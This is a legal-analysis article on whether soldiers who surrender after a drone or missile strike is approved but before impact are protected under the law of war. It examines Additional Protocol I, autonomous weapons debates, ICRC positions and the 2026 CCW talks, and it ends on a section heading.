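# Surrender Between the Approval of a Strike and the Weapon's Impact

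## How a remote strike unfolds and what counts as surrender

A remote strike is an attack with a guided or remotely flown weapon whose operator is elsewhere, often kilometres away and watching through a camera. Such strikes have become common. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. But a remote strike takes time to arrive, so a person can surrender between the strike's approval and the weapon's impact.

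In a hypothetical case, an infantry unit launches a small loitering munition, an expendable drone that carries a warhead and can circle before it attacks. Minutes later, the operator's screen shows a soldier with a rifle walking along a treeline. The operator identifies him as an enemy fighter, the platoon commander approves the strike, and the operator commands the drone to dive. The soldier hears it, looks up, drops the rifle and raises both hands. The drone is still diving, and the operator still has video.

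### The steps of a strike

It helps to break a strike into six steps:

1. **Find.** Someone, or some sensor, notices a possible target.
2. **Identify.** The operator works out who or what it is and whether the law allows an attack.
3. **Approve.** A human authorises a strike on that particular target.
4. **Release or commit.** Release is the moment the weapon leaves its launcher or aircraft. Commit is the command that sends a weapon already in the air into its final run.
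5. **Terminal phase.** This is the last part of the flight, when the weapon is homing on the target.
6. **Impact.**

The order changes with the weapon, and so does what an operator can do once approval has come.

| Weapon | Usual order | After approval, the operator can |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired from a drone | Find, identify, approve, release, terminal phase, impact | Often keep guiding it |
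| Loitering munition | Release, find, identify, approve, commit, terminal phase, impact | Abort the attack, on many models |
| FPV drone | Release before or after approval, then a piloted run to impact | Steer away while the link holds |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Find, identify, approve, release, terminal phase, impact | Do nothing to the missile after release |

The crew of a large armed drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, follow the steps in the textbook order. The drone stays overhead after launch, and its camera keeps running. If the missile homes on a laser spot, the crew are still guiding it, because they must hold the spot on the target until impact. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), an earlier version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, accordingly classed laser-guided munitions as "manually guided by the operator".

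With a loitering munition, the search for a target comes after the launch. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 of these weapons and stress that the people launching one need not know when or where it will strike. Their fullest example is the Israeli Harop. Its crew sets a holding area before launch, and the Harop flies itself there and circles. The operator picks a target from the video, and the Harop tracks the target and dives on it. According to the manufacturer, the operator can abort the dive and attack again with the same munition, but Bode and Watts could not verify how armies use the Harop in practice.

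A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small attack drone that the pilot flies through its onboard camera, usually until it hits. Perrin de Brichambaut (2025) describes FPV drones in Ukraine as civilian machines that both sides refit with explosives at fairly low cost. The pilot commits to the strike by steering at the target, without a separate command. Approval can come before or after launch. If a reconnaissance drone has already spotted a soldier in a trench, a commander may approve the strike before the FPV drone takes off. If the pilot launches the drone to search for a target, approval has to come during the flight.

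A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch and takes no further commands, so its operator may clearly see a man raising his hands but be unable to stop or divert the missile.

**The gap** is the time from approval to impact. For a missile fired from a drone, it is any wait before release plus the missile's flight. For a loitering munition, it excludes the launch and the circling, which come before approval, however long they last. If the soldier in the invented case had dropped his rifle while the drone was still circling, the operator would only have had to hold off. For an FPV drone that a commander sends at a target already spotted, the gap includes the whole flight out, and the pilot may not see the person until near the end. The gap lasts from seconds to tens of minutes, depending on the weapon.

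### Who picked the target

All of this assumes that a human chose the person under attack, which isn't true for some weapons. The Pentagon's current definitions, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), classify weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

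Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, a human identified the target. The label doesn't indicate whether anyone can call the weapon back, which matters at least as much to a person trying to surrender as who chose the target.

The Harpy, an older Israeli weapon than the Harop, can stay up for nine hours while its onboard seeker searches an area for radar signals that match a preset profile. The human who launches it decides to destroy any enemy radar in that area during that time, and the Harpy selects the particular radar. Because nobody approves a strike on a particular target, the gap between approval and impact has no clear starting point. If the gap is counted from launch, it lasts for hours, during which the radar's crew might walk out with their hands up and no operator would have to be watching. Bode and Watts note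 that the Harpy can break off its attack and return to circling if the radar stops transmitting. Raised hands would not stop the attack, because the seeker detects only radio emissions.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't settle whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. The problem is harder if the target is an infantry squad, because one of the scattered soldiers may have surrendered in the meantime, and the approval covered the squad as it was.

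The facts about actual use are also disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer denies. The definitions may also change, because a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

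If a human picked the target, the question is whether the approval still holds when the weapon arrives. No human has judged a person whom the weapon selected, so the decision to examine is the earlier one to switch the weapon on for that area and length of time.

### What counts as surrender

The central rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty came into force on 7 December 1978, and 169 states had joined it by April 2010, according to the official edition, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Under Article 41, nobody may attack a person "recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized to be *hors de combat*" ("out of the fight"). This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself,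 or "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

The words "should be recognized" are important for remote strikes because an operator is not excused merely by failing to notice the raised hands. It also matters what the operator ought to have noticed.

Much the same rule applies to states outside the treaty. The ICRC's study of customary law, the law that grows out of states' general practice, restates it as Rule 47 and applies it to civil wars as well as wars between states.

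Neither text explains what a clear expression of surrender looks like. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, went through military manuals and past incidents to fill the hole and proposed a three-stage test:

- Has the person done a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to take part in the fighting?
- Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the other side to discern it?
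- Has the person submitted unconditionally to the other side's authority?

This is one scholar's reading of state practice and binds no court, but it separates questions that people tend to run together.

Surrender requires a positive act, so retreat doesn't count. The signal that military manuals most widely accept is laying down weapons and raising the hands. The official commentary on Article 41 adds that a soldier taken by surprise can raise his arms while still carrying a weapon, which matters for someone who has a rifle slung on his back as a drone comes down. A white flag is less reliable because French and Belgian manuals treat it as surrender, while the American one treats it as a request to negotiate.

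A person who wants to surrender must make that clear, according to *Korbely v. Hungary*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. During the 1956 uprising in Hungary, an insurgent leader with a hidden handgun quarrelled with an officer and then drew the gun, and the officer's men shot him. The court held that he had not clearly surrendered. He needed to lay down his arms and raise his hands, or at least raise his hands. The soldier in the invented case laid down his arms and raised his hands.

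Buchan judges whether the other side could discern a surrender by what a reasonable combatant in those circumstances would have noticed. He doubts that someone who misses a surrender while attacking at speed and at night would violate this standard. But a commander who has the enemy pinned down might reasonably have to check with binoculars or night-vision goggles before attacking.

Neither example fits a drone operator exactly. The camera is already on the target, so the operator has nothing extra to fetch, but the picture may be narrow and shaky, and it changes fast in a dive. In the 1991 Gulf War, US tanks with plough blades buried Iraqi soldiers in their trenches, including some who had tried to surrender. The American government afterwards took a hard line on late surrenders, arguing in a report that a soldier who fights to the last moment takes a risk, because his opponent may find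 it "difficult (if not impossible) to halt an onrushing assault". That argument applies well to a fire-and-forget missile, but less well where one operator with a live picture and a working abort command could stop the attack alone.

**Submission.** Surrender requires continued submission. A person loses protection if he refuses reasonable orders to kneel, lie down or stand still, or if he attacks, tries to radio his own side or destroys equipment. When a drone is diving at a soldier, usually nobody is giving orders, so he can only stay visible and do nothing threatening.

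It is hard to judge whether someone who starts running is still surrendering. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, describe an example in which 40 men lay down their weapons and walk towards their captors, and 20 of them suddenly start to run. The runners might be fleeing danger, or the surrender might have been a trick, and Jasutis and colleagues conclude that the captors may attack the runners. But a captor fifty metres away has his own life to protect, while an operator several kilometres away is usually not in danger, although friendly troops near the target might be. A man who drops his rifle and then throws himself sideways to avoid the blast is probably not trying to "escape" in the sense of Article 41, which is about evading capture, but on the operator's screen he could look like someone who is.

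### Surrendering to something that cannot take prisoners

Lawyers have long argued about whether troops on the ground can surrender to an aircraft. In a US military log from the Iraq war that WikiLeaks published in 2010, Apache helicopter pilots reported that two insurgents had come out of a truck wanting to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them. The scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong", and Buchan agrees. The men had to make their intention to surrender clear.

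Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project, the subject of Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), invites Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. DroneXL (2026) reported that Russian troops near Kharkiv surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot, with no Ukrainian soldier in the engagement zone. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, lists attacks on people who have clearly shown an intention to surrender among the typical violations with unmanned weapons.

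The current disagreement is over a condition in the US military's law of war manual. Under the manual, an offer of surrender takes effect only if the other side can feasibly accept it, meaning that taking custody is practical and safe. The manual gives an example close to the invented case, in which the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft, then raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft can't land to take them into custody, so on this view they have not become *hors de combat*.

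Jasutis and colleagues reject the condition because Article 41 contains nothing like it and the word "offer" wrongly suggests that an attacker may decline. They add that a unit unable to hold its prisoners must release them unharmed, so a lack of custody cannot by itself restore the right to attack. They seem right about the text of Article 41. The gun-crew example is persuasive because the pilot has only a few seconds to see the hands and react, but the requirement that the other side could discern the surrender already covers that.

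The difference matters in practice to the soldier at the treeline, because no enemy is near enough to take him prisoner. His raised hands might not count if custody is the test, but if Jasutis and colleagues are right, the gesture counts from the moment the operator sees it or should have seen it.

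## What the law asks once the weapon is on its way

Suppose the commander in the treeline case made no mistake before the drone's dive. The operator correctly identified the soldier, who was carrying a rifle and had given no sign of wanting to surrender. If the soldier drops the rifle during the dive, the commander may well ask why that should matter, since the strike was lawful when he approved it.

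On the most convincing reading of the treaty, though not the only one, a surrender made after launch matters for as long as someone can still stop the weapon. That reading leaves a hard question about weapons that nobody can stop.

### Three answers for the commander

The simplest answer is that a strike's legality is fixed when the weapon is released, because a commander can act only on what he knows and the law judges him on that basis. Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, collects authorities on a related question that give this answer some support. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the judges asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed when contemplating the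 attack. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to ensure that every target was military, and instead required them to do everything feasible to verify it. On this view, if the commander met that duty, a surrender two seconds before impact is a misfortune that does not make the strike unlawful, much as when a soldier raises his hands under a falling shell.

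This answer also gives every army the same duty. Otherwise, a side with steerable missiles would owe its enemies more than a side with howitzers. The answer also gives nobody a reason to fake a surrender. The philosopher Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, warned that fighters could easily fool an autonomous weapon that couldn't recognise a feigned surrender. They would signal surrender whenever they were vulnerable and go back to fighting once the weapon had moved away. The same trick could work on a drone pilot who always breaks off a strike when someone signals surrender.

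A more demanding answer is that the duty to stop lasts until impact, wherever stopping is feasible. An FPV pilot is still steering the drone at the soldier when the soldier raises his hands, so he is still carrying out the attack. Similarly, a rifleman whose first shot was lawful may not keep shooting after his target throws down his weapon.

Military manuals already recognize that an approval can become outdated. Under the British manual, Sari reports, commanders should keep reviewing their target lists because, for example, an enemy headquarters stops being a target once the formation using it moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, the duty to verify continues after a person is put on an approved list, and the Norwegian manual requires the attacker to identify a person again after losing sight of him. These rules govern the period before an attack, but their reasoning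 also applies during the weapon's flight, because facts can change and somebody may learn of the change in time to act on it. The duty doesn't require the impossible, because it ends at the last abort point, the latest moment at which a command can still make the weapon miss.

However, that limit leaves a loophole, because a commander who doesn't want a duty to stop can choose a weapon that nobody can stop. On the most demanding answer, the duty therefore also covers the choice of weapon, and using one that can't be stopped needs its own justification. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper updated in 2026, makes this argument about harm to civilians. An attacker can't excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the weapon's limits if the precaution would have been feasible with a different weapon. The rules may then require a weapon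 that lets a human intervene before the strike. In the case of surrender, a good justification might be that jamming would cut any control link, or that nothing else could reach a gun crew in time.

### What the treaty text supports

The duty to call off an attack is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions an attacker must take. Under paragraph 2(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that "it is not prohibited by the provisions of this Protocol to attack" it. Article 41, which protects people who have surrendered, is one of those provisions, so checking for surrender is part of verifying the target.

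Paragraph 2(b) is narrower. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the attack would probably cause excessive harm to civilians. It doesn't mention surrendered fighters, and neither does Rule 19, the ICRC's restatement of the same duty as customary law, which requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

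The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 can be read to cover surrendered soldiers, since a soldier whom nobody may lawfully attack is arguably no longer a military objective. The ICRC seems to take this view. It describes the duty as covering any attack that would violate the principle of distinction, and it treats the ban on attacking surrendered combatants as part of that principle. But this reading stretches the text, because Article 57 is in the part of the treaty on the civilian population, its opening paragraph is about sparing civilians, and "special protection" normally refers to things like medical units.

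Article 41 and its counterpart in customary law, Rule 47, can largely cover surrender after launch without help from other rules, because neither has a clause about timing. But a ban on attacking people who have surrendered applies to a diving drone only if the attack is still going on during the dive. If the attack ended when the operator pressed the button, there was nothing left to prohibit by the time the soldier raised his hands.

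Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves unclear whether an attack is a single act, such as the launch or the explosion, or continues from one to the other. The scholars whom Sari surveys disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. Proposed starting points include the moment someone activates the weapon, the moment it identifies a possible target and the moment it selects one. An analogy with laying a mine supports activation. The ICRC also acknowledges that views differ.

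Most of that debate is about when an attack starts, but the commander needs to know when it ends. The wording of Article 57 helps, since it requires attackers to suspend an attack in some circumstances, which they can only do while the attack is still in progress. The drafting history helps too. In its 1973 commentary on the draft, as Sari describes it, the ICRC explained that those who launch an attack had duties separate from those of the planners because the planners' observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might have changed since.

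The reason the drafters gave applies to anyone who learns of a change while he can still do something about it. A defender of the release answer can reply that they were thinking of a pilot who looks at the target before dropping his bombs, not of a bomb already falling. That may well be true, but in 1977 few people could do anything about a munition in flight. The release answer is right about shells and fire-and-forget missiles because nothing can be done after release, but it doesn't follow that release has the same effect when the attacker can still intervene.

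A laser-homing missile or an FPV drone hits only if its crew or pilot keeps guiding it. If they keep guiding it after they see the surrender, they are plainly attacking a surrendered man. The case is less clear for the many loitering munitions that fly the dive themselves once the operator commits. An operator who sees the raised hands and does nothing has only failed to send a wave-off, the command that breaks the munition out of its attack. The duty to cancel in Article 57 is a duty to act, but it does not expressly cover this case. The argument against him therefore has to be that his attack is still under way, that the soldier is its object, and that letting it run is a way of carrying it out. That argument seems sound, since he set the dive in motion and could still end it, but it takes one more step than the argument against the FPV pilot.

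The question of who bears the duty is easier. Some delegations at the drafting conference, including Switzerland's, thought the precautions in Article 57 could concern only senior commanders. State practice has moved toward including lower ranks. Sari notes that the British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack is carried out, and an operator with a working abort command does.

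### How sure the operator has to be

A raised hand may be ambiguous on a small, shaking picture. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 57, planners who have even slight doubt about a target must call for more information. Sari reports that many have rejected this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. National standards vary. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which rules out mere speculation.

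States wrote these standards mainly for deciding whether someone is a fighter or a civilian, and designed none of them for a diving drone. Between approval and impact there is usually no time to gather information, so the operator must either let the weapon continue or call it off. Sari favours the view that the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk posed by a mistake, which suits this situation well. Calling off a munition that can circle and attack again gives up little military advantage, so a fairly weak sign of surrender should be enough. The operator can reasonably want a clearer sign if the target is a mortar crew that was firing on his own troops a few seconds earlier.

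Under the US Law of War Manual's custody condition, a later surrender would make no legal difference in most remote strikes, because nobody is near enough to take the soldier prisoner. One objection is that Article 41 contains no such condition. Another is that the condition creates a problem under a different article.

Article 40 prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this or fighting on that basis. This is known as the ban on denying quarter. Sparrow points out that if people cannot surrender to a weapon that has no means of taking prisoners, the weapon need not recognise surrender, but the side that sends it over enemy troops for long periods leaves them no way to survive by giving up. He was writing about autonomous weapons, but the point applies almost as strongly to an army that fights mainly with drones and holds that nobody can surrender to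 one. An American commander who relies on the custody condition to avoid Article 41 therefore moves closer to breaching Article 40.

The condition responds to a real difficulty. Sparrow acknowledges that soldiers who surrender to a weapon that can't capture them may be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no unit arrives to take them prisoner. Each side might then suspect every such surrender, which he thinks would be disastrous. That is a reason to work out how people should surrender to drones, but it doesn't justify killing those who have already surrendered.

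### Whether the choice of weapon needs defending

The claim that an unstoppable weapon needs its own justification has less support in the text. Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means of attack, in order to avoid or minimise incidental harm to civilians. The ICRC's argument for choosing a weapon that a human can stop rests on this rule. A surrendering soldier isn't a civilian, so the rule doesn't require attackers to choose a particular weapon for his sake.

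Article 40 is the other possible basis, depending on what its ban on denying quarter requires. Sparrow notes that if it requires combatants to safeguard the opportunity to surrender, using a weapon that removes the opportunity is a breach. If it only prohibits deliberately denying quarter, a commander who would have preferred a more capable weapon has not breached it. Sparrow reports the usual view that soldiers have no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking. That favours the narrower reading. So does the ordinary practice of war, in which armies fire shells and rockets at each other and no one expects every gunner to justify not using a weapon he could call back.

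The ICRC takes a middle position on autonomous weapons that can't recognise surrender. It argues that using them against people may amount to denying quarter, depending on the circumstances, particularly if an army uses them in swarms or on a large scale. Repeated strikes on people already out of the fight would then be expected. On this view, Article 40 is about a way of fighting, so a single missile would rarely breach it.

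A commander who has broadcast surrender appeals to a surrounded unit and seen some of its members surrender knows that others may follow within minutes. If he has a munition that an operator can call off but fires a slow missile that nobody can, and it kills someone who surrenders during its flight, he will struggle to attribute the death to bad luck. No article expressly requires him to choose the munition that can be called off. But he had reason to expect the surrender, and this bears on whether he did everything feasible to verify that the attack was lawful when he fired.

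### Sparrow's torpedo

Sparrow's article is the fullest treatment of weapons that cannot be stopped after launch, but it covers the ethics and not the law. He begins with a torpedo, either an older one that runs straight or a modern one that homes on its target by sonar and takes no further commands. The target ship might surrender during the minutes the torpedo is in the water. From published range and speed figures, Sparrow estimates that the American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo could run for as long as forty minutes against a target at maximum range, and that several other countries' torpedoes could run for about thirty.

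If the ship surrendered during the torpedo's run, Sparrow writes, its destruction would be "a tragedy, but not a war crime". In his view, the person who authorised the shot bears no moral responsibility, provided that at launch the ship was a legitimate target, had made no sign of surrendering and, "perhaps", was not about to surrender. He sees no ethical problem in a torpedo that can't recognise surrender by itself, though one might wish that the crew could abort the run.

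He uses the torpedo to think about autonomous weapons. A weapon is on a "tight leash" if it is fast or close enough to hit soon after release, and if it chooses among a few targets that people are already watching at launch. Whoever launches it can check that none of the targets is surrendering. That person remains responsible, and the weapon doesn't need to be able to recognise surrender.

On a "long leash", the weapon may travel or loiter for a long time, or it may have wide freedom to choose its targets. His standard example is an unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping across a large area. Such a weapon is more likely to meet a ship that has surrendered, although the chance doesn't grow in proportion to time, because navies eventually take surrendered ships into custody. The person who launches the submarine has little idea which ships have surrendered or are about to.

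Sparrow first considers the view that none of this makes a moral difference. On this view, whoever launches the weapon is responsible for what it does. That person should estimate how often the weapon fails to recognise a surrender and how likely it is to encounter one, given its role, area and targeting criteria. If the combined risk is low enough, the launch is acceptable.

He raises two objections. One is that an estimate of risk may not count as a reasonable precaution. If attackers owe precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake, rather than a low error rate to the world at large, then someone has to consider that person, and nobody does when the weapon is on a long leash. The other objection is about denying quarter. The analogy with naval and land mines doesn't settle the question. A 1907 convention requires free-floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour,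 and the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, but anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines remain lawful even though they can't recognise surrender either.

He remains undecided. He thinks a commander may perhaps accept the risk, and responsibility for it, if it is small enough, but still has the intuition that it is wrong to launch something that might strike a target months later, whether or not the target has surrendered. He also sees that his own account of the tight leash makes the problem worse. If an autonomous weapon is simply a weapon, then launching it is an attack on everything it might hit, and the more targets fit its criteria, the more likely it is that one of them has surrendered.

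Sparrow's argument is persuasive about the torpedo as he describes it, but the leash measures two different things. One is time, and forty minutes is a long time. The other is whether a human picked this target and looked at it before firing. The torpedo case feels easy because a human did look and because the crew can do nothing afterwards. If the crew could steer the torpedo away and the ship surrendered in the tenth minute, "tragedy" would no longer describe what happens in the fortieth. Sparrow's verdict excuses people who could not have stopped the weapon and had no reason to expect the surrender, so it does not excuse a commander who could have recalled the weapon.

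He considers several ways around the problem, including one directly relevant to operator-controlled strikes, in which an autonomous weapon needs a human's permission before each attack. A person would then be responsible for recognising surrender, but the weapon would be slower and could not work without communications. The problem would also remain, because the target could surrender after the human approves the attack but before the weapon arrives.

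### Weapons that find their own targets

Sari's article examines the same long-leash weapons under the duty of verification in Article 57. He divides the duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and finally confirm that the thing about to be hit is the thing just assessed. The last part, which he calls individuation, matters most here. Sari argues that the duty attaches to the specific person or object the attacker will strike. An attacker may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets in general and still not know whether the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

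An operator who has already selected a target must verify it before launching the attack. When the weapon has to find its own target, the operator has no particular target to verify at activation, so the duty to verify continues until the weapon has selected a specific one.

For the commander at the treeline, verification comes before the order to dive, because a human picked the soldier. Anything that happens during the dive falls under Article 41 and the duty to cancel. Someone who activates a searching weapon and walks away has not finished verifying the target and has left part of that work to the machine.

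How much has passed depends on the weapon. Sari's modest case is the Harpy, which hunts radars. The radio emission that identifies a radar also defines the category of lawful targets, so the match requires no separate judgement. His more demanding case is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that compares camera images with learned pictures of a type of target. He imagines a weapon like it that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle, ranks the ones it finds and tracks the one it selects until it strikes. In this case the learned features only stand in for the legally relevant ones, and some time passes between detection and impact.

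Neither example involves people who might surrender, but the analysis also applies to them. Verification includes checking that no provision of the Protocol prohibits the attack. If that check remains open until the weapon has selected a person, something has to establish at that moment that he hasn't surrendered. No signal identifies a soldier who is still fighting the way emissions identify a radar. Sparrow suggests that a machine might find enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm, but a man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still match.

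The ICRC's 2026 position, by contrast, is that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it, and that each strike on a specific person or object is an attack that began at that moment. Only humans may make the legal assessments, and by definition no human intervenes after activation, so humans must make all the assessments beforehand. The commander must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for any change he could reasonably foresee.

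This view also puts the legal work early, but it is much stricter than the view that release settles everything, because the commander has to answer in advance for surrenders that haven't happened yet. The ICRC doubts that anyone could do so when the targets are people. A fighter's status can change within seconds, and a machine working from sensor data might not be able to tell a soldier laying down a weapon from one about to shoulder it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

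For weapons aimed at objects, it proposes that states allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons operate, and keep them away from civilians. People would have to be able to supervise the weapons and deactivate them in time, and a weapon without that feature would need to destroy or neutralise itself.

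The proposed limit on duration matters most for surrender, because the shorter the time a weapon is active, the fewer people can surrender unseen while it searches. The restriction to military objects helps less than it may seem, because many of them have crews. A tank is still a military object after its crew have reversed the turret, opened the hatches and climbed out, which Sparrow gives as the usual way for armoured vehicles to surrender.

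Sari thinks the ICRC's account of verification can't be right. If humans must finish all the legal assessments before activation, and one of those assessments can't be made until the weapon has selected its target, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states don't. The alternative is to drop the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine, and Sari finds nothing in Article 57(2)(a)(i) that reserves every step for a human. He still holds that those who plan or decide upon the attack remain bound, and that the weapon must have the capabilities needed for the tasks delegated to it.

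Sari's reading fits the text better, because Article 57 is about "the objectives to be attacked" and these don't yet exist when someone activates the weapon. But the two views differ much less when it comes to surrender. The ICRC's view is that the commander can't foresee a surrender well enough to activate the weapon against people. Sari's view requires the weapon to perform the final check itself or pass it back to a human who can. Until a machine can recognise surrender reliably, both views rule out letting such a weapon seek out and attack people without human supervision.

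### The rolling text and the review conference

States have been negotiating over these weapons in a UN Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair produced successive drafts, known as the rolling text. Agreement on them was always conditional. Under the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no part had consensus until the whole text did.

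The version of 5 June 2026 is cautious about intervening after activation. According to Sari, its paragraph 12 makes human judgement and control necessary for complying with international law, but adds that this doesn't imply constant direct human control. The right level depends on factors such as the operational context and what the weapon can do. The measures that sub-paragraph 12A requires for putting this into practice include a responsible chain of command, with "assessment of legal obligations by a human". The chair's summary of the talks recorded the same understanding, that compliance need not involve real-time human control at every stage.

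So the June text doesn't generally require that someone be able to follow every weapon to impact. It leaves this to a judgement about context, though the point is decisive for a person who surrenders in front of an autonomous weapon. Sari complains that the text doesn't specify which functions a commander may hand over or what the varying level of human involvement consists of. Several delegations also objected that human control was too vague and not an existing rule of law.

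The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the outcome as significantly watered down. The group's report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. But after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, the final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing the reference to design is a setback for anyone who wants people to be able to stop a weapon after launch, because engineers decide whether it will accept an abort command when they design it.

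The next step was the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which made them a majority of its members. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

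Under the new mandate, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity and urged states to negotiate an instrument, as 163 countries had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. The limits on duration and the requirement of timely deactivation therefore remain proposals.

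Even a strong treaty on these lines might not protect the soldier at the treeline. Under sub-paragraph 1A of the June text, a weapon doesn't count as autonomous if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target. The ICRC's paper also excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to functions such as navigating or locking on to a target chosen in advance. The new rules would therefore not cover most weapons that an operator sends at a particular person, including FPV drones and missiles fired from larger drones. Articles 40, 41 and 57 would still govern them.

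## How long the gap lasts and how much of it can be used

A commander's duty to stop a strike ends at the last abort point, so before launch he needs to know how much time that will leave. The length of the gap is a poor guide. Near the end no command can make the weapon miss, and before that the operator loses time to the video link, his own reactions and the command link. The remainder is the usable time:

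**Usable time = gap − (seconds between last abort point and impact) − (video delay + time to notice and decide + command delay)**

To derive the formula, suppose the soldier at the treeline drops his rifle *t* seconds after the approval. The operator's screen shows this after the video delay. The operator then takes time to notice and decide, and his command takes time to reach the munition. The command has to arrive by the last abort point, so *t* plus these three delays can't exceed the gap minus the time between the last abort point and impact. The usable time is the largest *t* that meets this condition.

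Suppose the approval comes just as a 10-second dive begins. The signal takes a quarter of a second each way and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice and decide, a total delay of 2 seconds. If the munition needs 4 seconds to pull out, the surrender must be visible in the first 4 seconds of the dive (10 − 4 − 2). If it needs only 2 seconds, the first 6 seconds count. A soldier who raises his hands in the eighth second surrenders too late to be spared in either case, even if the operator sees him clearly.

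The American Switchblade 300, a small loitering munition, sprints at 161 km/h, or about 45 metres a second. At that speed, if the last 6 seconds before impact are lost, the operator has to act on a picture taken from at least 270 metres away, or 180 metres if only 4 seconds are lost. If the camera can't show raised hands at that range, the operator has no usable time, even if the formula gives some.

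The result is therefore an upper limit, and people often do worse. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the Air Force inspector general found evidence of a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch. Nobody on the targeting team acted on it, although two minutes is far longer than any delay in the formula.

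### Flight times and signal delays

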